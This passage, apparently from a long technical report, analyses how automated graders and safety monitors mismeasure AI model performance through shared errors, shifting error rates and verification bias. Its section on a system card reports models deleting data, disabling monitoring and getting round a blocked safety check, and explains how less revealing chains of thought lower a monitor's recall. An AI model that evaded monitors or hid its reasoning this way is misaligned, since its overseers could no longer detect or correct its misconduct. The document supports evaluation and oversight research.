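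Li tested the shared correction on real coding agents. Three graders compared 20 pairs of successive agent versions on 250 software issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, seeing only the issue and the agent's proposed code change. The repositories' own tests supplied the reference labels. Without correction, the graders' estimates of the change in success rate were off by 3.8 percentage points on average. Correcting both versions' results with the old version's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse.

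Part of that increase comes from dividing sampling noise by a small J. In two sets of simulations of graders with no differential error, Li found that reusing error rates multiplied the average error by about 1.5 on average in one set and 1.7 in the other, compared with just over five in the real data.

### What makes some responses harder to grade

Trajectory length is one possible cause of unequal label accuracy. AgentRewardBench is a public collection of web-agent trajectories judged by both experts and automatic graders. Ameur and colleagues quote figures for three of the automatic graders, which accepted 84% to 88% of successful trajectories in the shortest third, but 18% to 48% in a third made up of long trajectories and ones cut off at a limit. If failure is the fault being detected, the false-alarm rate therefore rose from 12–16% to 52–82%.

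Ameur and colleagues take these figures from "a prior analysis" of the benchmark's public data. They do not identify that analysis and did not rerun it. They use the figures as motivation and say the figures don't show that length alone caused the drop.

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) offers more direct evidence. The evaluators it tested were fairly steady on trajectories under 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but their accuracy fell sharply beyond 32,000 tokens, where several did worse than chance. Accuracy fell most steeply for evaluators that read two trajectories side by side. A new model that produces longer trajectories than the old one could therefore be harder to grade, even on the same tasks.

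Li's own analysis of AgentRewardBench covers 1,106 trajectories from four agents and compares failures on the same tasks. All 15 automatic evaluators marked Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures as successes more often than other agents' failures, by five points on average. They made this error less often for Llama 3.3, the weakest agent.

Gaps of this size can change which of two closely matched models ranks first. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) reports that Claude ranked first on AgentRewardBench under expert labels, while GPT-4o ranked first under labels from GPT-4o-mini. By Li's count, the two agents were only 1.7 points apart under the expert labels.

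In the same leaderboard study, a correction fitted to any three of the four agents improved predictions of which of the fourth agent's trajectories had succeeded, which is some evidence in favour of sharing. But better predictions for individual trajectories do not guarantee a better comparison between agents. When Li reused error rates across the same four agents, the average error in the comparisons rose from 4.3 to 6.7 points.

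Differences in agents' habits can also make labels more accurate for one model than for the other. τ-bench tests customer-service agents and scores them by whether they leave a database in the correct state. On its retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded nine points less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but when GPT-6 Sol graded the conversations, GPT-4o came out 17.8 points ahead. Li traced much of this reversal to a rule against calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke the rule in every conversation, while GPT-4o broke it in 43% of its successful retail conversations. Nearly a third of the grader's reasons for rejecting Claude's successful conversations cited the rule. The database score doesn't measure compliance with it, so whether these rejections are errors depends on whether the developer counts following policy as part of success.

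Graders sometimes remain accurate on new material. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within the limits set for a task, had an expert label 100 long trajectories without seeing the grader's verdicts. The grader had flagged half of them, and the expert found no violations in the other half. The grader's estimated false-alarm rate was about 10%. This is good evidence that the grader worked well on the new trajectories, but because the results pool the agents, they don't show whether it was equally accurate for each one.

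### How training changes the error rates

Training a model can change a labeller's error rates even if the labeller stays the same. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gives a model higher rewards for responses that people prefer. A wrong answer gets a low reward if the rater catches it, but can get as high a reward as a right answer if the rater misses it. Training therefore tends to remove the faults that raters notice and leave the ones they miss.

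The grader flagged 160 of the 200 faulty responses in the table of 1,000. If training against this grader eliminates 120 of those 160 and none of the 40 it missed, faults fall by 60%, from 200 to 80, but correct flags fall by 75%, from 160 to 40. The grader's sensitivity drops from 80% to 50%. In a worse case, training makes 80 of the 160 flagged faults convincing enough to pass, so correct flags halve while the number of faults stays at 200.

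This problem is well known when people do the judging. Li cites an experiment by Wen and colleagues, first reported in 2024, in which people accepted more of a model's wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF. That experiment used much older models, and human judges rather than graders.

In Li's more recent study of 35 coding agents, with success rates from 20% to 78%, graders passed more of the stronger agents' failed patches. On the same tasks, the difference between the stronger and weaker halves was 21 to 26 points. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and how often graders passed its failed patches was 0.82, averaged over three graders. It was 0.94 in a follow-up with eight agents that used different software, though on the same issues.

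The graders also rejected fewer of the stronger agents' working patches. Both patterns lower a stronger agent's flag rate and so exaggerate the benefit of an upgrade. On average, the graders overstated the improvement from one version to the next by 2.8 points, whereas constant error rates would have understated it. One change to a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent lowered its measured success rate by 0.4 points, but two graders reported gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points.

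This association doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the agents differ in their underlying models, settings and software. Faulty tests could also contribute if they reject more working patches from strong agents than from weak ones. Li used GPT-5.5 to re-examine 175 patches that failed the tests but that most graders accepted. Its verdicts contradicted the test results for 23% of them, with no sign that this share rose with the agent's success rate.

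Persuasive summaries don't seem to be the cause. Li randomly varied whether graders saw an agent's closing message about its work. When they saw it, the share of failed patches they passed changed by between −1.5 and +0.6 percentage points, so a large average effect is unlikely.

These results make it more plausible that the deception monitor has a recall of 37% on the newer model. In Li's data, GPT-6 Sol caught between 31% and 98% of failed patches, depending on the agent. But the agents at those extremes differ greatly in ability, and judging a patch is a different task from reading a chain of thought for deception.

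Some developers rerun their grader on a fixed set of old, labelled responses to check that it is still reliable. This detects changes in the grader but not problems caused by the new model's responses. To detect those, a developer needs labelled responses from both models, and the number needed depends on the tipping point. About 20 faulty responses from each model would usually be enough to tell a recall of 84% from one of 37%, while telling 84% from 70% takes about 140 from each.

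### GPT-6 Astra's fewer flags

For example, the system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that in simulated coding work on 54,218 tasks, OpenAI's monitor raised 34 flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour by Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the 53% reduction mentioned earlier. Because the counts are so small, statistical uncertainty alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

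OpenAI identified misaligned behaviour by judging each model's chain of thought. In separate tests, it found that Astra's reasoning was generally less revealing than Sol's, because it tended to be shorter and often left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needs. Astra was also better at controlling its reasoning. When told to follow a rule about it, such as avoiding certain words, Astra complied in 61% of medium-length chains of thought, compared with 16% for Sol. This ability increased during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the reasoning directly.

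If a monitor depends on reasoning that has become less revealing, it will miss more misbehaviour and raise fewer flags. If the monitor raised no false alarms, this would explain the whole reduction in flags if its sensitivity for Astra was 47% of its sensitivity for Sol. For example, it might catch 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and 37% of Astra's.

The section of the card that reports the comparison doesn't give a sensitivity or false-alarm rate for either model. OpenAI's tests of how much the reasoning reveals can't supply these rates, because they use different tasks and their summary score combines both kinds of error.

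Some evidence suggests that sensitivity did not fall that far. The higher-severity category includes deleting data without permission and disabling monitoring systems, which a monitor may be able to recognise from the actions themselves. When OpenAI gave monitors only the actions and outputs, the monitors did better on Astra than on Sol. The gap between the two models in how much their reasoning revealed also narrowed when the chains of thought were longer. Astra improved on tests of observable conduct too. After a safety check blocked a command, Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of trials and Astra in none. Astra's behaviour probably improved, but the flags alone are not enough to measure the improvement.

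OpenAI describes the simulation as an additional signal about risk inside the company, not a direct measure of safety for outside users. It also says that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should weigh the alignment results alongside the limits of monitoring and the models' awareness of being tested. Astra showed such awareness in its reasoning on 9.6% of the tasks, and Sol did on 2.8%. On the tasks where neither model showed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer higher-severity flags than Sol. But this check can't detect awareness that a model doesn't write down in its reasoning.

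## Checking whether the labeller repeats the mistakes it should catch

A grader may be less accurate on one model's responses because it makes the same mistakes as that model. Suppose a model gives the wrong year for a treaty, and the grader, working from memory, would have given the same wrong year. The grader passes the response, so the error isn't counted in the flag rate.

Statisticians call this a failure of conditional independence. Two labellers are conditionally independent if, among faulty responses, knowing that one missed the fault doesn't help predict whether the other did, and the same holds for false alarms among sound responses. They are conditionally dependent if their mistakes coincide more often than they would under independence. For example, two antibody tests for the same infection are conditionally dependent because both miss patients who have not yet produced antibodies.

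Incorporation bias is a more direct version of the problem, in which the result of the test under study helps to form the reference. If doctors diagnose heart disease partly from a stress test, the stress test will agree with their diagnoses partly because it helped determine them. The same bias arises when an AI researcher scores a detector against labels that the detector, or a closely related one, helped to produce.

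### When the grader and the model make the same errors

The effect on a fault rate is easiest to see when the grader's own answers are the answer key. Suppose a grader gets 200 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions wrong, and when it and a model both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 300 | 100 |
| Of these, on questions the grader also gets wrong | 150 | 80 |
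| Of these, identical to the grader's answer (missed faults) | 90 | 48 |
| Right answers that the grader marks wrong (false alarms) | 50 | 120 |
| Answers flagged | 260 | 172 |

The new model makes 67% fewer errors than the old one, but the grader flags only 34% fewer answers. The grader misses 30% of the old model's errors and 48% of the new model's, because it also gets wrong most of the questions that the new model still gets wrong. It also flags 120 of the new model's correct answers, on questions that the grader itself gets wrong.

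The 60% comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, and understated that of stronger ones.

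Choosing a grader from another company helps somewhat, but how often two models share errors depends more on their accuracy. On the first leaderboard, sharing a developer raised a pair's agreement on errors by about two percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised it by more than five. The strongest available grader is therefore likely to share many errors with a strong new model.

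Some of this agreement may come from wrong answer keys. If two models both give the right answer to a question with a wrong key, the analysis counts them as making the same error. If 5% of the keys are wrong, up to a third of the errors recorded for a model with a 15% measured error rate could be correct answers. This would inflate agreement most among accurate models, which is the pattern Kim and colleagues found, but it is unlikely to explain all of the gap between 60% and 33%.

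More recent work has the same ambiguity. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language-model graders with Jev, another kind of automated judge, and finds that the language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. Shared training data, unstated marking conventions or disagreement among the human raters could each explain this, and the paper's results can't separate these causes.

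Adding more graders does not remove an error that they all make. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated that nine graders' verdicts carry about as much information as two independent votes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated that ten graders are equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes.

### Questions the grader can't answer

A grader usually judges a response instead of comparing it with its own answer, so it could in principle recognise a correct answer that it would not have produced. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how often this happens. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Experts then marked 1,200 responses from six models as correct or incorrect.

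Without a correct reference, graders agreed closely with the experts only on questions the graders had answered correctly themselves. In one test, GPT-4o had to pick the correct response from a pair. On questions it could not answer, using its own answer as the reference lowered its kappa with the experts from 0.86 to 0.16. Ambiguous marking is unlikely to explain the drop, because the researchers had excluded the 14% of responses on which the experts reached no clear verdict.

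These failures are mostly missed faults. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the Singapore research group AICET, had 14 models grade feedback that the same 14 had written on 366 faulty Python programs. Overall, the graders accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback, so J was below 0.25. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, at 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. General leniency could produce such figures without any shared errors, and would have the same effect on a fault rate.

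Weakness on hard questions also explains much of what researchers have called self-preference, a grader's tendency to favour its own responses. Earlier studies measured how often a grader chose its own wrong answer over another model's right one. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added a control by replacing the grader's wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer to the same question and asking the grader to choose again. If the grader chose the wrong answer just as often, authorship could not explain its preference.

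Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. A real effect remained in some models, particularly larger ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, subtracting the control reduced Llama-3.1-8B's preference for its own wrong answers from 35.5% to 0.3%, but reduced Llama-3.3-70B's only from 65% to 23%. Most of the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and many were small, so the size of the remaining effect in current graders is uncertain.

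This result is less reassuring about a fault rate than it sounds, because the graders still chose the wrong answers regardless of who had written them. Barring models from grading their own responses would remove the errors that come from self-grading, but would leave the larger problem of questions that the grader can't answer.

For the GPT-5 system card, o3 checked factual claims from both o3 and gpt-5-thinking. If o3 was more likely to accept its own false claims, the check understated o3's error rate, and the newer model's improvement was larger than reported. o3 had web access while grading, which should have made it rely less on what it had learned in training. If a developer grades both models with the newer one instead, the same kind of bias could exaggerate the improvement.

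A developer can check for this problem by having the grader answer the evaluation questions before it sees any responses. If people have labelled some of the responses, the developer can then compare the grader's sensitivity on the questions it got right with its sensitivity on those it got wrong.

### When the grader also wrote the training data

Developers often train new models on text written by older ones. If the same older model later grades the new one, it may favour responses that share its own habits. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage* by having GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained one copy of Mistral-7B and one of Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the trained copies in pairs on two public sets of prompts.

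The study's preference leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate with its own teacher as grader exceeds its average win rate across both teachers. The score was 23.6% for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. At that score, a student that won half its comparisons on average would win about 62% when its own teacher graded and 38% when the other did. The score was close to zero for the students of GPT-4o and Llama, so the effect does not appear for every pair.

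| Relation between the grader and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer was itself trained on the grader's output | 19.3–22.3% |
| Different models from the same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The training method also mattered. The 23.6% came from training the student to imitate its teacher's answers. When the teacher only chose the better of two responses for the student to learn from, the score was 5.2%.

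The graders were about as accurate as chance at identifying their own students' responses, but a small classifier told the three students apart 82% of the time. The bias seems to come from style. When another model rewrote the responses to remove their style but keep the content, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. So a grader's failure to recognise its student's work isn't evidence that it will grade that work fairly.

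These figures describe preferences between whole responses, and the score doesn't show which of the two graders was closer to the truth. Li and colleagues found the least leakage on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. A count of false claims should therefore be less affected by leakage than a rating of helpfulness or tone. Judgements about whether a response is evasive or misleading probably fall in between.

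### Reference answers from an independent source

The best-supported remedy is to give the grader a correct answer that it did not write. Krumdick and colleagues found that expert-written references raised every grader's agreement with the experts. With such a reference, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B could outperform GPT-4o without one.

The reference has to be right. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, kappa with the experts was 0.69 with an expert-written reference, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. A reference that GPT-4o wrote and people verified gave 0.61, so a model can write the first draft if someone checks it. Skipping the check is risky, since 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written references that came with the older benchmark were wrong or poorly reasoned. Writing and verifying each new financial question and its answer took about an hour.

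*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measures how much extra information helps a grader on 500 question-and-answer pairs. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Doubling this and subtracting one gives J. J was 0.29 when the grader had only the question and answer, 0.70 when it also had relevant background knowledge, and 0.84 when it had a reference answer instead. The reference answer helps partly because correct answers in this test repeat it, which makes them easy to pass.

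On short factual questions, graders given reference answers agree closely with human judgement. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports 98% to 100% agreement with a human annotator, depending on the question type. Longer answers leave more room for error. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, a grader given the official answers caught 97% of the wrong responses but also rejected 15% of the right ones, including some that were less specific than the official answer. The reference largely solved the problem of missed faults, but the false alarms raised the measured fault rate from 28% to 38%.

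References work less well when many answers are acceptable. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* also tested 310 summaries, and the grader flagged more correct sentences when it had a reference summary. The evidence for this is weak, since the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring rules. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that when a question has several right answers, a grader that sees only the reference gives low scores to correct answers that the reference omits, and that averaging several graders can't fix this if they all use the same reference.

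Graders also sometimes ignore the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and found that graders often followed what they had learned in training instead. Changing the prompt did not fix this. Because the experiment used wrong references, it does not show that graders ignore correct ones. But a grader that falls back on its training when the two conflict will ignore a correct reference on the questions where its training is wrong, which are the ones where it most needs the reference. The Krumdick results suggest that correct references still recover much of the lost agreement.

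Human labels can lose their independence too. University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people saw a system's assessment before confirming or changing it. They usually agreed with it even when it was wrong. A developer who shows raters the grader's verdict therefore introduces incorporation bias, because the verdict influences the label meant to test it.

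### How shared errors distort a detector's score

A detector study has two labellers, the detector and the reference, so dependence between them directly affects the result. If 200 of 1,000 responses are faulty, a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 flags 160 of the faulty responses and 80 of the 800 sound ones. A reference with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 170 faulty responses and 40 sound ones, or 210 in all.

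The detector's apparent sensitivity is the share of those 210 responses that it also flags. If its errors are independent of the labeller's, it flags 136 of the 170 faulty responses (0.80 × 170) and 4 of the 40 sound ones (0.10 × 40). Its apparent sensitivity is then 140/210, or 0.67, below the true 0.80.

If the errors overlap as far as possible, the reference also catches every faulty response that the detector catches, and the detector repeats every false alarm by the reference. Both then flag the same 160 faulty responses and 40 sound ones, for an apparent sensitivity of 200/210, or 0.95. The same detector and reference can therefore produce a score that is far too low or far too high.

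In general, with subscripts D for the detector and R for the reference:

apparent sensitivity = [θ(s_D s_R + c₁) + (1 − θ)(f_D f_R + c₀)] / [θs_R + (1 − θ)f_R]

Here c₁ is the share of faulty responses that both flag, minus the share expected if they flagged independently, and c₀ is the same difference for sound responses. In the example, c₁ can be as high as 0.12 and c₀ as high as 0.045.

If a share ε of the reference labels is wrong, the detector's apparent accuracy can differ from its true accuracy by at most ε. In the example, the reference is wrong on 70 responses, or 7%. The detector's true accuracy is 88%, and its apparent accuracy is 83% if the errors are independent and 95% if they overlap as much as possible. With a reference that agrees with people on 98% of responses, overlapping errors can raise apparent accuracy only about two points above true accuracy. The error in sensitivity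 can be much larger when faults are rare, because a few wrong labels can make up a large share of the responses that the reference flags.

Including the detector's output in the reference labels can make part of its score meaningless. Suppose a researcher counts a response as faulty whenever the detector or the grader flags it. Every flag from the detector is then correct by definition, and the detector's apparent specificity is 100% however many false alarms it raises.

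### Correcting the detector's score

In medicine, the main corrections for a reference with known error rates come from Gart and Buck, Staquet and colleagues, and Brenner. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) showed that the first two corrections are algebraically the same and compared them with Brenner's.

The Staquet correction works by counting how far the reference's verdicts depart from what it would give if every response were sound. With independent errors, the detector in the example flags 240 responses, and the reference passes 100 of them. Had all 240 been sound, the reference would have passed 95%, or 228. Each faulty response among them lowers the expected number of passes by 0.80, the reference's J, so the detector must have caught (228 − 100)/0.80 = 160 faulty responses. The reference flagged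 210 of all 1,000 responses, compared with 50 if all had been sound, so there are (210 − 50)/0.80 = 200 faulty responses in total. The corrected sensitivity is 160/200 = 0.80, which is right. The formula is:

corrected sensitivity = [g(1 − f_R) − b] / (e − Nf_R)

where g is the number of responses that the detector flags, b is the number of those that the reference passes, e is the number that the reference flags, and N is the total. A matching formula gives specificity.

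Brenner's correction for independent errors also uses the reference's sensitivity and specificity. In the form given by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues, it in effect treats the reference labels as true and adds the reference's errors a second time, so it moves the estimate further from the truth when the errors are independent. The table shows the sensitivity and then the specificity that each of the two corrections gives for the example, where the true values are 0.80 and 0.90.

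| Overlap in errors | Uncorrected | Gart–Buck and Staquet | Brenner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (independent) | 0.67, 0.87 | 0.80, 0.90 | 0.57, 0.85 |
| Half the maximum | 0.81, 0.91 | 0.99, 0.95 | 0.68, 0.88 |
| Maximum | 0.95, 0.95 | 1.18, 0.99 | 0.79, 0.91 |

When the overlap is half the maximum, the two biases nearly cancel and the uncorrected score is almost right. The Staquet correction then raises it to 99%, wrongly suggesting a nearly perfect detector. At the maximum overlap, the same correction gives a sensitivity of 118%, which is easier to recognise as an error because it is impossible. Brenner's correction comes closest at the maximum, but only because its downward bias happens to offset the upward bias from shared errors.

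The 2021 simulations showed the same pattern. When the errors were independent, the Staquet correction was accurate whether the new test was better than the reference, worse or equally good. However, Umemneku Chikere and colleagues recommend using more than 200 cases when the new test is better. Brenner's method consistently underestimated sensitivity by more than 0.1. Both methods failed when the errors were positively correlated. In one such scenario, the new test had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80, the reference had 0.90 for both, and the covariance between their errors was 0.05 among both faulty and fault-free cases. Applying the Staquet formula to that scenario gives a corrected sensitivity above 100% at any fault rate below about 31%.

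The choice of correction method can change a medical decision. In 261 patients with HIV, a test for abnormal cells had an uncorrected sensitivity of 0.65 when judged against biopsy, an imperfect reference. Brenner's correction lowered it to 0.50, which would discourage doctors from using the test, while Staquet's raised it to 0.89.

Both corrections also need accurate estimates of the reference's error rates on the responses being scored. These are hardest to get when faults are rare, and the 2021 study warns that the Staquet method can give impossible results when fewer than 10% of cases are positive. Suppose the researcher believes the reference's false-alarm rate is 6% when it is really 5%. At a fault rate of 20%, the corrected sensitivity is 0.84 instead of 0.80. At a fault rate of 2%, it is 1.94, which is impossible because sensitivity cannot exceed 1.

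Before applying the Staquet correction, a researcher should therefore test for shared errors on responses that people have labelled independently. In the example, the reference misses 30 of the 200 faulty responses. A detector that misses 20% of all faulty responses would also miss about 20% of those 30 if its errors were independent of the reference's, and all 30 if the errors overlapped as much as possible. The same comparison works for false alarms. If the errors overlap, it is better to score the detector against the human labels than to use a correction that assumes independent errors.

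### *The Illusion of Progress*

Detector research includes a clear example of a reference and a detector that respond to the same irrelevant feature. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-examines methods that researchers had mostly scored against ROUGE-L, the word-overlap measure described earlier. An answer counted as a hallucination if its score against the reference answer was below 0.3.

ROUGE-L penalises long answers. If the reference answer is "William Shakespeare", an n-word answer containing those two words in order scores 4/(2 + n). Any correct answer of 12 words or more therefore scores below 0.3 and counts as a hallucination. Many detectors also give longer answers higher suspicion scores. Eigenscore, which measures how consistent a model's internal states are across repeated answers, had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with answer length in this study. When such a detector wrongly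 flags a long correct answer, the ROUGE label is wrong too, so the mistake counts as a correct detection.

The study took about 11,600 questions from three public datasets and collected answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. It scored six detectors against ROUGE labels and again against labels from GPT-4o-mini. The score was AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

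| Detector (Mistral answers to Google search questions) | ROUGE labels | Grader labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Perplexity measures how improbable a model's words are according to its own probabilities. The study's headline figure of 45.9% is the drop in the perplexity detector's score divided by the lower score. Divided by the original score, the drop is 31%. The detector lost about three-quarters of its apparent advantage over the chance score of 0.5. The score for semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers, dropped least.

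The study's results are more mixed than the steep drops "across all methods" described in its conclusion. Averaged over the three datasets, all six detectors scored lower on Mistral's answers, but three scored slightly or moderately higher on Llama's. The gaps also tended to shrink when the prompt included five example answers, which encouraged the models to answer in the expected format.

Answer length alone was a competitive detector. With example answers in the prompt and grader labels as the reference, the average length of ten sampled answers scored 0.713 on Mistral, which beat four of the five established methods tested and came close to semantic entropy's 0.732. On Llama it scored 0.721 but beat only one of the five. The study also lengthened answers by repeating their content, and after four repetitions one AUROC figure rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

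Length may still help to identify real hallucinations, since the answers the grader marked wrong tended to be longer. But the study counts refusals as hallucinations, so a detector also gets credit for flagging answers in which the model declined to guess.

The evidence for the grader's labels is a check of 200 of Mistral's answers, each judged by three people with a kappa of 0.80. The grader and ROUGE each caught 96% of the hallucinations, but 74% of the grader's flags were correct, compared with 40% of ROUGE's. (The researchers write at one point that ROUGE has high precision, which contradicts both these figures and the abstract.) They chose the sample to include a balance of cases where the two methods disagreed. The check is good evidence that the grader was better than ROUGE, but its rates don't describe the full dataset and can't be used in a Staquet correction.

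The study acknowledges that it tested few models and datasets, and that its grader is "not without its own biases and limitations". Later work gives the caveat about the grader more weight. For example, Valjakka and colleagues found that a grader's accuracy depends heavily on its prompt.

Labels from a language model cause particular trouble when the detector being tested is also a language model. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a benchmark in which models answer questions from supplied documents and several people label each answer. The researchers also had a language model label the answers, and its labels matched the human labels 74.9% of the time. They then scored the same detectors against both sets of labels.

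| Detector | Accuracy, model's labels | Accuracy, human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Grader prompt with three added examples | 93.0% | 73.8% |
| Automatically improved version of that prompt | 91.3% | 71.8% |
| SelfCheckGPT (compares repeated answers) | 74.7% | 75.7% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 68.5% | 72.7% |

The first two detectors score very well against the model's labels but only moderately against the human ones. Both are variants of a basic grading prompt that had the same accuracy on the human labels as the labeller, 74.9%, so the labeller very probably used that prompt. If the first detector's errors had been independent of the labeller's, the two would have agreed on about 62% of answers instead of 93%. Because a quarter of the labels were wrong, shared errors could have raised the detector's measured accuracy by at most 25 points, and they raised it by 19.

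Using the human labels also reverses the ranking, moving SelfCheckGPT from third place to first, and puts all four detectors within four points of one another. Chen and colleagues used models from 2024 and earlier, and newer graders may make fewer errors on these documents. Still, although replacing word overlap with a grader removes the bias towards detectors that respond to length, it can introduce a bias towards detectors that resemble the grader.

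## Choosing which cases people check

Careful human labels can show whether a grader treats two models alike and whether it repeats their mistakes. They take time, so people usually label only some of the responses. Developers often choose those that a grader flagged, that two labellers disagree on, or that an earlier model got wrong. These responses are useful for finding problems, but a percentage calculated from them can be badly wrong, and labelling more cases chosen in the same way doesn't fix this. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), the US medical regulator's advice to test makers, says the same of studies of patients, where a larger study does nothing to reduce bias but choosing the right subjects may.

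### Checking mostly what the grader flagged

Suppose a model writes 10,000 responses, of which 500 are faulty. The grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, so it flags 400 faulty responses and 475 sound ones. People check all 875 flagged responses and a random 5% of the rest.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (all checked) | 400 | 475 | 875 |
| Passed | 100 | 9,025 | 9,125 |
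| Passed and checked | 5 | 451 | 456 |

Among the checked responses, the grader caught 400 of 405 faults, an apparent sensitivity of 99%, and passed 451 of 926 sound responses, an apparent specificity of 49%. Its true sensitivity is 80% and its true specificity is 95%. This distortion is called verification bias.

Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. Each passed response had a one-in-20 chance of a check, so each checked one counts 20 times. The five missed faults become 100 and the 451 sound responses become about 9,025, which restores the sensitivity of 80% and the specificity of 95%. In general:

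corrected sensitivity = N₁a / (N₁a + N₂b)

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of flagged and passed responses, a is the faulty share of the checked flagged responses, and b is the faulty share of the checked passed ones.

Correcting for verification bias can reverse the conclusion about a medical test. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, describe a hypothetical cancer scan whose sensitivity falls from 91% to 57% after correction while specificity rises from 58% to 91%. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* reports that, in real data on breast cancer diagnosis, the correction lowered sensitivity from 97% to 86% and hardly changed specificity.

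The method assumes that, among responses given the same verdict by the grader, reviewers are as likely to check faulty ones as sound ones. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". Choosing responses at random satisfies it, but choosing passed responses that look suspicious or that users complained about violates it. If that made faulty responses about three times as likely to be among the 456 checked, reviewers would find 15 faults instead of five. The corrected estimates would then be 300 missed faults and a sensitivity of 57%. A developer who has recorded which responses users complained about can avoid this error by sampling and weighting those responses separately.

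If people check only the flagged responses, the grader's sensitivity remains unknown. Checking the 875 flagged responses gives the grader's precision, 46%, but the 9,125 passed responses could all be faulty or all be free of faults, so its sensitivity could be anything from 4% to 100%. Checking only flags can still show which of two graders is more sensitive if both labelled the same responses, because the one with more confirmed flags caught more of the faults. It can't show which of two models has fewer faults when one grader labelled both. If the new model has half as many confirmed flags, it may have half as many faults, or the grader may be missing more of them.

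### How many missed faults the check finds

Even a random check can give a poor estimate, because the corrected sensitivity depends on the few missed faults that reviewers find. In more than nine out of ten random draws, reviewers in the example would find between two and nine. Finding two would give a corrected sensitivity of 91%, and finding nine would give 69%. The corrected specificity would be 95% either way. Checking 30% of the passed responses, or about 2,700, would narrow the likely range for sensitivity to roughly 75–85%.

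Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in published studies. One study of a human papillomavirus test reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for detecting cervical cancer. Only 122 of its 435 participants had the reference examination, and among those examined, nobody with a negative test had the disease. One missed case would have lowered the estimate to 70%. The estimate of 65% in a heart-scan study with 32 missed cases was much more stable. Changing the number of missed cases to 25 or 40 would have moved it by only three points.

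The number of missed faults that the checks find matters more than the number of checks. In one set of simulations by Cronin and Vickers, 60% of patients had the reference test, but almost none of the checked patients with low scores had the disease. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 67% of the time. In another set, only 10% of patients had the reference test, but the checks found more missed cases, and the intervals contained the true value 93% of the time.

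Finding no missed violations in a small sample is weaker evidence of a grader's accuracy than it appears. The expert who checked ScopeBench's grader found no violations in 50 trajectories that the grader had passed, but up to about 6% of all passed trajectories could still contain violations. If the grader passes far more trajectories than it flags, it could be missing most of the violations.

The difficulty is greatest when faults are rare. In the simulated coding work described earlier, OpenAI's monitor raised 34 higher-severity flags across GPT-6 Astra's 54,218 tasks. If it missed 34 more cases, reviewers would have to read an average of about 1,600 passed tasks to find one.

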